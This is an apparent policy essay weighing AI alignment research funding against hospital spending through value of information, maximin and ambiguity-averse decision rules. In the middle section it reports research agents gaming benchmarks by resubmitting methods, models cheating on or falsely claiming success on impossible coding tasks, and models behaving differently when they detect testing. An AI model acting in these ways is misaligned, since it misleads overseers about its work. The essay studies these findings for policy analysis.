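A method that halves the rate at which a model deceives people in tests may not halve the risk of a catastrophe caused by deceptive AI. If only one in every 1,000 deceptions is the kind that leads to disaster, a method could remove half of all deceptions, or even 999 of every 1,000, without reducing the risk. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, which leaves their agents nothing to optimise. They also found that training against a single benchmark didn't give results that carried over to others, which makes it hard to assume that improvements carry over to situations nobody has tested.

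Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned, because that would require putting it in a position to cause serious harm and seeing what it did. Researchers instead study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and then judge how much the results imply about the advanced AI. There is no clear standard for this judgement, and people often get it wrong. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment they may come to light only after a company has released a dangerous system.

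Adding more tests helps less when they can all fail for the same reason. If three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model and their errors are independent, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. If they rest on the same false assumption, all three can miss it as often as one time in ten. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would then understate the chance that all three miss by a factor of 100. One assumption that tests can share is that models behave the same way whether or not they are being tested. AISI searched more than 2,700 test transcripts and found no model reasoning about underperforming on purpose, but in a few cases a model detected that it was being tested and acted differently.

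Misleading research can even raise the risk if it leads a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect such errors but do not measure how often they occur. Their argument also doesn't justify ignoring known failures, since a model that deceives people less is probably somewhat safer. But nobody can convert 85% of the deception gap into a percentage-point reduction in the chance of catastrophe, which a budget calculation needs.

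### Diminishing returns and the supply of researchers

Even a reliable estimate of what past research achieved wouldn't settle how much to spend next, because funders try to pick the most promising projects first, so later ones tend to add less. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk removed grows with the square root of spending. If the first $100 million removes 10 units of risk, the second $100 million removes only 4.1, for a total of 14.1. The average is 7.1 units per $100 million, about 1.7 times what the second $100 million achieved.

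In Jones's formula, too, the first dollar is the most productive, but this may not be true of a young field. Early money pays for benchmarks and tools such as Petri, which make later projects cheaper, and for training people who can supervise others. The next $100 million could therefore achieve more than the previous $100 million. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist and one of Bowkis's co-authors, called alignment "under-resourced" in a UK government release. He is well placed to know, but he works for an organisation that would receive the extra money.

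The Alignment Project's average grant was about £450,000, so $1 billion would pay for roughly 1,650 projects of that size. This is about twice the number of applications in the first round and 16 times the number that AISI thought worth a full proposal. More money would attract more applicants, and large experiments can use a lot of computing power. Even so, most of the $1 billion would have to go to people who aren't yet working on the problem or to projects unlike those AISI has chosen so far. DSIT said in February 2026 that another round would open that summer, but AISI now says on its website that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

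Counting a programme's hires can also overstate what it adds. AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If someone leaves a company's safety team to join a government institute, the total number of safety researchers stays the same. The move may still be worthwhile, because the government can publish results that a company would keep to itself.

Automated researchers might remove part of this limit. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while they paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than one person's eight-hour day, excluding the processors used for training. Automation works only where a benchmark already exists and experiments are short. Some serious failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If each experiment took a week instead of 30 minutes, five agents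 would need 30 weeks to try 150 methods. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could fall behind capability research for this reason.

People would still have to check the results, too. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Agents behave worse when a task can't be done honestly. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Cheap agents could therefore ease the shortage of people who do experiments but leave too few people who can tell whether the results mean anything.

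### Safety work that speeds up dangerous capabilities

Safety research often makes AI systems easier to sell. The British government presents this as an advantage. It describes lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, and alignment research as a way to remove that barrier. If the research succeeds, people will rely on AI sooner and developers will earn more money, which they can spend on building stronger models.

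Some projects have a more direct effect on capabilities. One of the 60 in the Alignment Project, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, studies a training method whose results should be easier to predict. The researchers will also test whether a related technical change makes training faster and improves performance, which would help anyone building a more powerful model. Chen and colleagues have published the code for their automated researchers, and someone could point a similar system at coding benchmarks instead of safety benchmarks.

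Testing for a dangerous capability can require developing it. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around a model to find out how well models can attack computer systems, and this made the model better at such attacks. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tests secret to prevent misuse, which makes the tests harder for outsiders to check.

These side effects can change a budget decision even when they are smaller than the benefits. In the invented billion-dollar example, the research cuts the risk by one in 100,000, which is worth 3,300 lives, while the hospitals save 400. If faster AI development cancels 88% of that reduction, the two options are about equal. If it cancels more, but not all of it, the hospitals save more lives even though the research still lowers the risk on balance.

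The size of the effect depends on what would have happened otherwise. Companies already spend enormous sums on capabilities, and they might have found a grant holder's technique themselves a year later. The danger also varies between projects. Work on keeping stolen models out of criminals' hands does little to help developers make models stronger, while work on training methods may help them a lot. A funder can ask applicants about this before paying them. The answer also matters for timing, since Gan finds that committing to a fixed plan before knowing how well safety research works does little harm unless the research also advances capabilities.

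### What a pilot is worth

A government that doesn't know whether research works can pay to find out before committing the full sum. Economists call the expected gain from the better choice this allows the "value of information."

Suppose the research in the billion-dollar example has a 20% chance of being strong and an 80% chance of being weak. Strong research has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and weak research has a one in 10 million chance. The table shows the lives saved.

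| The government | Strong research (20%) | Weak research (80%) | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys hospital care | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Funds the research now | 3,300 | 33 | 686 |
| Learns the truth, then chooses | 3,300 | 400 | 980 |

Without further information, the research is the better choice, because it saves an expected 0.2 × 3,300 + 0.8 × 33, or about 686 lives, compared with 400 for hospitals. Learning first whether the research is weak raises the expected number of lives saved to 980. The gain of 294 comes entirely from the case where the research is weak and the government switches to hospitals, saving 400 people instead of 33. The $50 million for a pilot could instead save 20 lives at $2.5 million each, so a pilot that revealed whether the research is weak would be well worth funding.

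Real pilots make mistakes, but one that identifies strong and weak research correctly 80% of the time would still provide information worth about 119 lives, well above the cost. Below about 66% accuracy, the information is worth nothing, because the research would look better than the hospitals even after a bad result, so the government would fund it anyway. Waiting for the pilot could also make the research less effective, perhaps because dangerous systems arrive in the meantime. If waiting for a perfect pilot reduced the effect of strong research by more than about 41%, the government would do better to fund the research at once.

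The greater difficulty is that a pilot produces research findings, while the government wants to know how much the research would reduce the risk. Suppose a pilot shows that a method removes most deception in tests. If programmes that barely reduce the risk are as likely to produce that result as programmes that reduce it a lot, then by Bayes' rule the result should not change the government's estimate. Nobody has the record of past risk reductions needed to check whether the two are equally likely to produce it.

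A trial on biological risk shows how people currently bridge this gap. The research group Active Site tested how access to language models affects people's laboratory skill. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. Their estimates moved closer together after they also saw each other's forecasts. They expected that the risk would be twice as high if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful. The trial measured laboratory skill, but the forecasters still had to judge how that skill affects the risk of an outbreak, and their agreement doesn't make that judgement correct.

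Staged funding has the same weakness, because a team can meet every milestone without reducing the danger. The AI Security Institute, for example, pays Alignment Project grants monthly in arrears, subject to reports on agreed milestones, so it can stop paying a team that misses them.

Failure is easier to observe. A pilot can show that a method doesn't work even in tests, that it makes models too slow to sell, or that no developer will adopt it. Each result is good evidence that a larger programme of the same kind would achieve little, and this is the information that has value in the example. If half of the weak programmes failed visibly and no strong one did, the pilot would save about 147 lives in expectation, compared with the 20 lost by funding it.

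## Maximin: choosing by the worst outcome

Some decision rules require no probabilities, so a government can use them even if it has no idea how likely a catastrophe is or how far research would reduce the danger. The best known is maximin. An official who follows it identifies the worst possible outcome of each option, however unlikely, and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

### Wald, Rawls and Gardiner

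In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1973) traces maximin as a theory of rational choice to a 1939 paper by the statistician Abraham Wald. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) distinguishes two ways of choosing a statistical method. One minimises the average loss, which requires probabilities for the states of the world. The other minimises the largest loss any state could bring, which is maximin applied to losses.

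Wald also described such a decision as a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Planning for the worst makes sense in that game because the opponent is looking for the most damaging move. It makes less sense when no opponent is choosing the state of the world to hurt the government, as when the government is uncertain whether a research programme will succeed. Engineers do have reason to design AI safeguards for the worst case, because a misaligned system might search for gaps in them as an opponent would.

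The philosopher John Rawls made the rule famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it, and argued that they would choose by maximin. He didn't recommend it for every decision, however. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes him as calling it a rule of thumb for situations with three features:

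1. The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or has very little confidence in them.
2. The chooser cares "very little, if anything" about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious dangers before anyone has proved them. He starts with a choice between two options. Under A, a person either receives $100 or gets shot. Under B, the person receives either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million might prefer A. Without any probabilities, B looks wiser, since the extra $50 isn't worth the danger.

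Gardiner concludes that governments should take precautions against the worst case whenever Rawls's three conditions hold, and he thinks they hold for climate change. The climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, and the damage could be catastrophic. He also argues that the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions, and that people should therefore care little about what they would give up.

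Gardiner adds that a threat must be realistic to count. Without this requirement, a government would have to guard against every imaginable disaster. Hopster, writing about decisions under climate uncertainty, says that everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree. But the requirement is hard to reconcile with the first condition because, as Sunstein notes, someone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already assigned it a very low probability. Gardiner can answer that people sometimes know that a chance is trivial without being able to estimate the chances that aren't. This answer works for an alien invasion but is less helpful for AI, where experts disagree about whether the chance is trivial. Gardiner also gives no probability below which a threat stops being realistic.

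Judgments about which threats call for maximin can also look wrong later. Gardiner also applied his principle to genetically modified crops, and Elster applied maximin to nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle matches our intuitions about the main environmental cases, and argues that a set of precautionary practices from navigation matches them better.

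### The worst state and the worst-off people

In a budget debate, "looking at the worst" can mean judging each option by the worst state of the world, such as a catastrophe that kills everyone, or by what happens to the worst-off people.

Rawls's thought experiment connects choosing by the worst outcome with giving priority to the worst-off people. If people don't know who they will be in a society and choose by the worst possibility, they must judge it as if they were certain to be its worst-off member. This leads to Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. A real government, however, already knows that some of its citizens are seriously ill, and helping them may do nothing about the worst possible state of the world.

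The invented billion-dollar example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that only the research would prevent, and no other catastrophe is possible. The table gives each person's chance of survival.

| The government buys | One of the 400 patients | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital care | 90% | 90% |
| Safety research | 0% | 100% |

The patients are the worst-off people in the country because they will certainly die without treatment. A government that cares first about their prospects chooses the hospitals, which raise their chance of survival from zero to 90%. Yet the research would prevent 33 million deaths in expectation, and the hospitals only 360. The government would still choose the hospitals if the chance of a preventable catastrophe were 99%, because they would give the patients a 1% chance of survival instead of none.

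The economist Harsanyi (1975) finds the same problem within medicine in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient would get the drug because that patient is worse off, even though it would do the other much more good. Arrow imagines treatments that keep people barely alive and with little satisfaction, but cost so much that they impoverish everyone else. A society that followed the principle would apparently have to buy them.

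Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and isn't meant to decide how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi replied that the size of the case is irrelevant. A country must also decide whether its scarce doctors should first treat the patients who would benefit most or the sickest, and that decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. His reply is convincing about size, but Arrow explains that Rawls meant his principles for choosing institutions, not for judging each allocation of money separately. They may therefore not apply to a single choice about how to spend $1 billion, though they might apply to a permanent rule for dividing the budget between health and research.

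It is also unclear whether Rawls would count sick people as the worst off. He compares people by their share of a few "primary goods", such as income, liberty and opportunity, which everyone needs whatever their plans. Arrow points out that a haemophiliac who needs $4,000 of treatment a year isn't as well off as a healthy person with the same income. If Rawls adds health to the list, he has to say how much income a given amount of health is worth, which is the sort of comparison the list was supposed to avoid. So the difference principle favours the hospitals only if health counts towards how well off people are.

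Most people seem to prefer a less extreme principle than maximin. Sunstein cites experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose a principle for distributing goods. Most wanted to raise average welfare as far as possible while making sure that nobody fell below a decent minimum. A government that followed this principle would spend the $1 billion on health care if that were needed to secure a basic level of care, and otherwise wherever it would do the most good.

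### The case for maximin in AI policy

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) argues for maximin in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to estimates of extinction risk. He points out that governments have long acted on dangers that nobody could quantify, including pandemics, climate change and genetic modification. He calls AI a prime example of a new technology that brings a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, and says that in such cases policymakers can choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome instead of waiting for precise numbers.

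Tokson also defends the estimates themselves. Like Bates, he would multiply the probabilities of the steps towards disaster, and he thinks past events can help estimate each one. For whether anyone will build superhuman AI, he points to games such as chess and Go, where machines already beat people. For misalignment, he mentions a system trained to sort data quickly that deleted the data instead. For the last step, he notes that other species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet.

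These two arguments don't fit together well. If the estimates are good enough to use, a government can calculate an expected value, and a 10% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of safety work without maximin. If they are too poor to use, maximin becomes more attractive, but Tokson can no longer rely on them to show that the danger is more than trivial. He could say that the estimates are good enough to show that the danger is realistic but not to support a calculation, which is a reasonable middle position close to Gardiner's.

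Tokson concedes that regulation might be wrong if policymakers judge that AI's benefits, though uncertain, outweigh its harms. A strict follower of maximin couldn't concede this, because under that rule benefits matter only if they occur in the worst outcome.

### Whether the rule is trivial

One objection to Rawls's second condition is that it restricts maximin to cases where the right choice is already obvious. People don't need a theory of choice to know that they should pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe.

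Real precautions usually require giving up more. Sunstein argues that following maximin on climate change would raise energy prices steeply and probably increase poverty and unemployment. A government that eliminated every worst case from AI would also lose extraordinary gains in health, safety and income. So people who want to apply the rule to such cases have to drop the second condition and argue that maximin is right even when it requires large sacrifices, which is much harder to defend.

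Safety research looks like a cheap precaution by comparison because, in the billion-dollar example, it costs about $3 for each of the country's 330 million people, and most of them would hardly notice. But 400 patients would lose their lives, and the condition of caring very little about the loss fails for them. The condition was simple to apply in Rawls's thought experiment, where one person makes the choice and bears the whole loss. In a real budget, the losses may fall on a small group while everyone shares the protection, and Rawls's wording leaves unclear whose losses have to be small.

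### Whether the rule requires infinite risk aversion

Harsanyi imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in the city. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but taking it means flying there the next day, and the plane might crash. Dying in a crash is worse than having a poor job, so someone who follows maximin must stay in New York, however safe the plane and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, they could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi thinks it irrational to let a bad outcome decide everything no matter how unlikely it is.

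Arrow gives the objection a mathematical form. Let *U* be a positive number that measures how good an outcome is. A cautious person can then maximise the expected value of

−*U*^(−*a*)

where *a* is a positive number that measures aversion to risk. The larger *a* is, the more a bad outcome counts against a good one. Arrow shows that as *a* approaches infinity, the ranking of options becomes the one that maximin gives. Maximin is thus the limiting case of a person who is infinitely averse to risk.

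Some made-up values for Harsanyi's job offers show what this means. Let dying have a value of 1, the New York job 10 and the Chicago job 20. If the plane crashes with probability *q*, a person with risk aversion *a* takes the Chicago job when

*q* + (1 − *q*) × 20^(−*a*) < 10^(−*a*).

The table shows the highest chance of a crash that this person would accept.

| Risk aversion *a* | Highest acceptable chance of a crash |
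|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% |
| 3 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 6 | about 1 in a million |
| 12 | about 1 in a trillion |

Even an absurdly cautious person, with *a* = 12, would board a plane that was safe enough. Only someone with infinite risk aversion would refuse to fly no matter how safe the plane was, and nobody behaves that way.

Sunstein replies that the objection assumes what it should prove. Harsanyi and Arrow describe someone who knows the odds, or acts as if they did, and gives the worst outcome far too much weight. Under pure Knightian uncertainty there are no odds, so choosing by the worst outcome implies no particular attitude to known risks. Rawls's first condition already excludes the flight to Chicago, because airlines have accident records.

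The reply is sound for pure uncertainty, but Sunstein accepts that the objection has some force when people know the limits of a probability. If officials know only that the chance of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, strict maximin could still require them to spend any amount to avoid it. A government considering AI safety research may know such limits. If it is confident that the research's chance of preventing a catastrophe is below the break-even point, it has good reason to prefer the hospitals.

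*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends modified principles that are less extreme than maximin and give bad outcomes extra weight but not all the weight. It bases them on dislike of risk rather than dislike of unknown probabilities. A government following these principles could spend more on safety research than expected value recommends and still treat a one-in-a-million danger as less urgent than a one-in-a-hundred danger.

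### Many possible catastrophes and one budget

Sunstein also imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or even 1,000 possible catastrophes whose probabilities it doesn't know. It faces an equal number of hazards with known probabilities, from 1% to 90%, whose outcomes range from bad to extremely bad but are never catastrophic. The society can remove any hazard at a high price. If it follows maximin, it spends its money on the possible catastrophes, and after paying to remove even one of them, it may have nothing left to prevent an extremely bad event that has a 90% chance of happening.

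This is a practical difficulty for a government. People who want more spending on preventing engineered pandemics, nuclear war or AI disasters can all describe an outcome that kills nearly everyone, and maximin cannot rank these risks if their worst outcomes are equally bad.

Applied strictly, maximin has an even odder result. Suppose ten hazards could each kill everyone, and the government can afford to remove only nine. The worst outcome is still that everyone dies, because the tenth hazard remains, so maximin ranks removing nine hazards, or any smaller number, no higher than removing none.

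### When Sunstein accepts maximin

Sunstein has become more cautious about maximin over the years. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2005) proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for dangers without known probabilities and found maximin appealing under uncertainty, especially when the outcomes are extremely bad.

Fifteen years later, Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it would probably reduce people's wellbeing. He allowed four exceptions:

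- The worst case is very bad and fairly likely.
- The worst case is very unlikely, but so bad that removing it is still worth the cost in expected value.
- The danger has a fat tail.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

In the first two cases an ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same precaution, so maximin adds nothing. The rule matters only in the other two, where Sunstein warns that removing the danger may cost a great deal or give up very large gains. He mentions "miracles", technologies with a small or unknown chance of an enormous benefit. Someone who looks only at the worst outcome would never pursue one.

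Before applying maximin, Sunstein asks in his 2024 article how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what a government would lose by avoiding it. Officials can often estimate both without probabilities. In his example, a government can ban a new technology or allow it, and allowing it would bring somewhere between a loss of $10 million and a gain of $2 billion a year. Maximin requires a ban, because a ban avoids the possible $10 million loss. Most people would risk that loss for a chance at the much larger gain.

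He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and choosing the safer option doesn't bring extremely large losses. In other cases, he thinks the choice requires judgment that decision theory can't settle. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he is willing to accept that people may take too many precautions as a result.

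### Maximin in the billion-dollar example

Maximin ranks buying hospital care and safety research equally, because the worst outcome of each is that all 330 million people die. Safety research doesn't rule out that outcome, because the catastrophe may be one that nothing prevents.

The example therefore also fails the main conditions for using the rule. Rawls assumed that maximin guarantees some acceptable minimum, and Sunstein wants one option's worst case to be much worse than the other's. Here neither option guarantees that anyone survives, and the two worst cases are identical.

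A government can break the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes. Harsanyi describes Rawls's version of this for people: if two societies are equally good for their worst-off members, compare the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on. The same method works for states of the world. Ordered from worst to best, the deaths in the three states are:

- Hospital care: 330,000,000, then 330,000,000, then 0
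- Safety research: 330,000,000, then 400, then 400

The worst outcomes of the two options are equally bad, but the second-worst outcome is better under research. Choosing research on this basis seems sensible at first, since a catastrophe that neither option would prevent is no reason to choose one over the other. Once the government sets that case aside, everyone could still die if it funds hospital care, but not if it funds research.

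But the tie-breaking rule also ignores probabilities, so Harsanyi's complaint about the flight to Chicago applies to it in full. The rule favours research even if the preventable catastrophe has a one in a trillion chance of happening, in which case the research would save far less than one life in expectation. It would also favour research if the money could save 100 million patients instead of 400, because 100 million deaths is still a better second-worst outcome than 330 million.

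The result also depends on the assumption that research can't backfire. Suppose that in a fourth state the research causes the catastrophe, perhaps because misleading results persuade a company to release a dangerous system. In that state, the country would have been safe if the government had bought hospital care instead.

| The government buys | Catastrophe whatever it buys | Catastrophe that only research prevents | Catastrophe that only research causes | No catastrophe |
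|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital care | 330,000,000 | 330,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety research | 330,000,000 | 400 | 330,000,000 | 400 |

Each option now leads to 330 million deaths in two states, so the worst and second-worst outcomes tie. The third-worst outcome is zero deaths with hospital care and 400 with research, so the tie-breaking rule favours hospital care. The choice therefore depends on a difference of 400 deaths, even though hundreds of millions of lives are at stake under either option.

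Expected value still strongly favors the research over saving 400 patients when the new state is included. If the research has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a one in a million chance of causing one, it reduces the chance of catastrophe by a net nine in a million, which saves about 2,970 lives in expectation. Under the tie-breaking rule, it makes no difference that success is ten times as likely as disaster.

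Gardiner's requirement allows officials to exclude the fourth state if it is unrealistic. Safety research could plausibly raise the danger, even if it is more likely to help, so officials would have to decide whether the chance of harm is large enough to count. The whole result depends on this judgment about a small probability, even though officials turned to maximin because they couldn't estimate small probabilities.

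The result also changes with how an analyst divides up the states, as it does when someone treats every state as equally likely. Suppose the analyst splits "catastrophe that only research prevents" into two states, one in which AI systems attack the power grid and one in which they release a virus. Hospital care then leads to 330 million deaths in three states and research in only two, so the tie-breaking rule favours research again. Splitting the state in which research backfires would shift the balance back towards the hospitals, so the rule can't settle how to spend $1 billion.

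### Why arguments for a ban do not carry over to research

Most arguments for maximin in technology policy concern bans and other restrictions, and assume the restriction removes the worst case. In Gardiner's example, a person who chooses option B can't get shot. Suppose advanced AI might kill all 330 million people but might also produce medicines that save a million of them. A ban that everyone obeys would give up the medicines, so its worst outcome is a million deaths. Without the ban, the worst outcome is 330 million deaths, so maximin favours the ban.

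Safety research doesn't offer the same protection. It may lower the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%, but the worst outcome would be the same. Since maximin ignores probabilities, a government that follows it strictly has no more reason to fund this research than to fund research that achieves nothing. It would have a reason only if the research guaranteed safety, which no one can promise.

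This also weakens some arguments for regulation. Tokson says that under maximin, regulation is justified if it "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk". But reducing a risk improves the expected outcome, not the worst one. He supports early laws such as SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. These requirements may well be worthwhile, but a catastrophe would remain possible, so under strict maximin they would be no better than having no requirements. Even a ban would be no better if one laboratory abroad could ignore it and build the dangerous system.

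Maximin also cannot help a government decide how much to spend. If everyone might die whether the government spends nothing, $1 billion or $100 billion, the three budgets have the same worst outcome and tie. If it breaks the tie by the next-worst outcome, it has to keep spending, almost regardless of what it gives up elsewhere, as long as the next billion would prevent a catastrophe in some possible state and would not cause one in any.

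Maximin favours measures that make the worst outcome less bad. Suppose the government could instead spend the $1 billion on a shelter in which 1,000 people would survive any catastrophe. The worst outcome would then be 329,999,000 deaths instead of 330 million, so under maximin the government would have to choose the shelter over both hospital care and research, even if research had a 50% chance of saving everyone. This is a good reason not to use maximin to divide a national budget.

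The rule is more useful for smaller decisions in which someone can limit the damage. If a laboratory tests AI agents on computers with no connection to any outside network, the agents can't break into another company over the internet during the test, however they behave. If the isolation is cheap and the test works equally well without a connection, Rawls's conditions hold fairly well, and the laboratory doesn't need to know how likely an attempted break-in is.

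## Rules for partly known probabilities

Expected value requires an exact probability for each state of the world, and maximin uses no probabilities. Governments often know something about the probabilities without knowing them exactly. A government's advisers may agree that a research programme has between a 1 in 10 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, but have no good reason to prefer one number in that range to another. Economists call this ambiguity, and they have proposed several rules for choosing under it.

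Daniel Ellsberg published the best-known example of ambiguity in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet $10 on red than on black, because they know that red has a one in three chance. The same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know that black and yellow together have a two in three chance. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely.

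### Maxmin expected utility

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule that allows Ellsberg's choices. The decision maker has a set *C* of probability distributions instead of one, and gives each option *f* the value

*V*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E_*P*[*w*(*f*)]

where *w* measures how good an outcome is and E_*P* is the expected value if *P* is the right distribution. In words, they calculate the option's expected value under every distribution in the set, keep the lowest result, and choose the option whose lowest result is highest.

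In the urn, the chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two-thirds, so a bet on black is worth nothing in the worst case, while a bet on red is worth $3.33. A bet on "red or yellow" is worth at least $3.33, and a bet on "black or yellow" is worth $6.67. The rule therefore favors red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", which are the choices Ellsberg described.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the formula from conditions on a person's preferences. Most are ordinary, such as ranking all options consistently. A less ordinary one, uncertainty aversion, requires that if someone is indifferent between two options, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either. A bet that pays $10 if the ball is black is worth nothing in the worst case, and so is a bet that pays $10 if it is yellow. An equal mixture of the two pays $5 if the ball is either color, which is worth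 $3.33 however many of the balls are black. This condition will matter when the government can divide its budget.

The theorem doesn't specify which distributions a sensible person would put in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* adds a stricter test, under which choosing one option over another is "objectively rational" only if its expected value is at least as high under every distribution. In the billion-dollar example, neither option passes if the range for *p* spans 1.2 in a million, where the two have about equal expected value. Maxmin expected utility still selects the option whose lowest expected value is higher.

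### One range, two answers

The answer can depend on which part of the danger the government knows. In the invented billion-dollar example, suppose the chance *p* of the catastrophe that only research prevents is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000. The table shows the highest expected number of deaths under each option when the government knows one other fact.

| What else the government knows | Hospital care | Safety research | Choice |
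|---|---|---|---|
| The unavoidable risk is 0.5% | 1,980,000 | 1,650,398 | Research |
| The total risk is 1% | 3,300,000 | 3,300,363 | Hospitals |

If the unavoidable risk is 0.5%, hospital care does worst when *p* is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then 0.6%, or 1.98 million expected deaths. Research removes the preventable risk, whatever its size, and leaves 1.65 million expected deaths from the unavoidable risk, plus 398 among the patients. The government chooses research because it leaves about 330,000 fewer expected deaths than hospital care does at its worst.

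If the total risk is 1%, funding hospital care leaves 3.3 million expected deaths whatever *p* is. Funding research does worst when *p* is 1 in 10 million, because it then prevents only 33 deaths in expectation, while 396 patients die for lack of hospital care. The government chooses the hospitals because, in this worst case, research would lead to about 360 more expected deaths.

For any given *p*, research compares almost exactly as well with hospitals whether the government knows the unavoidable risk or the total risk. The result ranges from about 360 lives worse to about 330,000 lives better. The choices differ because the uncertainty falls on different options. When the government knows the unavoidable risk, it doesn't know how much danger it would leave in place by funding hospitals, and research works like insurance against that danger. When it knows the total risk, it doesn't know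 how much the research would achieve.

Caution about the danger from AI favours safety research, but caution about whether that research will work favours hospitals. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* makes a related distinction between wanting to avoid the worst states of the world, wanting one's own actions to make a difference, and being wary of unknown probabilities. Someone who asks a minister to "be cautious about AI" could mean any of these, and the minister can't act on the advice without knowing which.

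The evidence on AI seems closer to the case where the total risk is known, since surveys estimate the total but not the part that research removes. But the total is uncertain too. If it could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, both options do worst at 10%, so a government following the rule has to assume a 10% risk and the least effective research. It would still fund the research if it were sure that $1 billion removes at least 1/92,000 of the risk. This threshold is low because the government assumes the highest risk, but it would still choose the hospitals if it thought the research might achieve nothing.

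### Hurwicz's rule and smooth ambiguity aversion

The hospitals' win in the table is narrow. Choosing them avoids a possible loss of about 360 lives and gives up a possible gain of about 330,000. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that gives some weight to the best case as well. Applied to a set of probabilities, it values an option at

*h* × (highest expected value) + (1 − *h*) × (lowest expected value)

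where *h* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures optimism. At *h* = 0 this is maxmin expected utility. With the total risk known, a government needs an *h* of only 0.11% to switch to research. With the unavoidable risk known, it would need an *h* of more than 99.89% to switch to hospitals. Under Hurwicz's rule, then, all but the most extreme pessimists and optimists choose research in both cases.

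In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object that maxmin expected utility and Hurwicz's rule both depend only on extreme probabilities. They imagine two policies that perform about equally well under the most and least favourable assumptions, while one does much better in between. Someone who follows either rule ignores that advantage, and may even choose the other policy because it does slightly better at the extremes.

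A smoother rule takes the middle of the range into account. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, value an option at

*V*(*f*) = Σ *μ*(*P*) × *φ*(E_*P*[*w*(*f*)])

Here *μ*(*P*) is how likely the decision maker thinks it is that *P* is the right distribution. The function *φ* is curved so that a fall in expected value counts for more than an equally large rise. If *φ* is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected value. The more sharply *φ* curves, the more the decision maker dislikes not knowing the odds.

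In a made-up example, the total risk is 1%, and two experts disagree about the chance that the research would prevent a catastrophe. One says 1 in 1,000, and the other says 1 in 10 million. The government gives the more hopeful expert a 1% chance of being right. It uses *φ*(*x*) = −*e*^(−*kx*), a standard form in which *x* is lives saved and *k* measures aversion to ambiguity. The table shows how many lives saved for certain the government would value as much as the research, after subtracting the lives the hospitals would save.

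| Aversion to ambiguity *k* | Value of research compared with hospitals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,937 lives better |
| 1 in a million | 2,451 lives better |
| 1 in 100,000 | 605 lives better |
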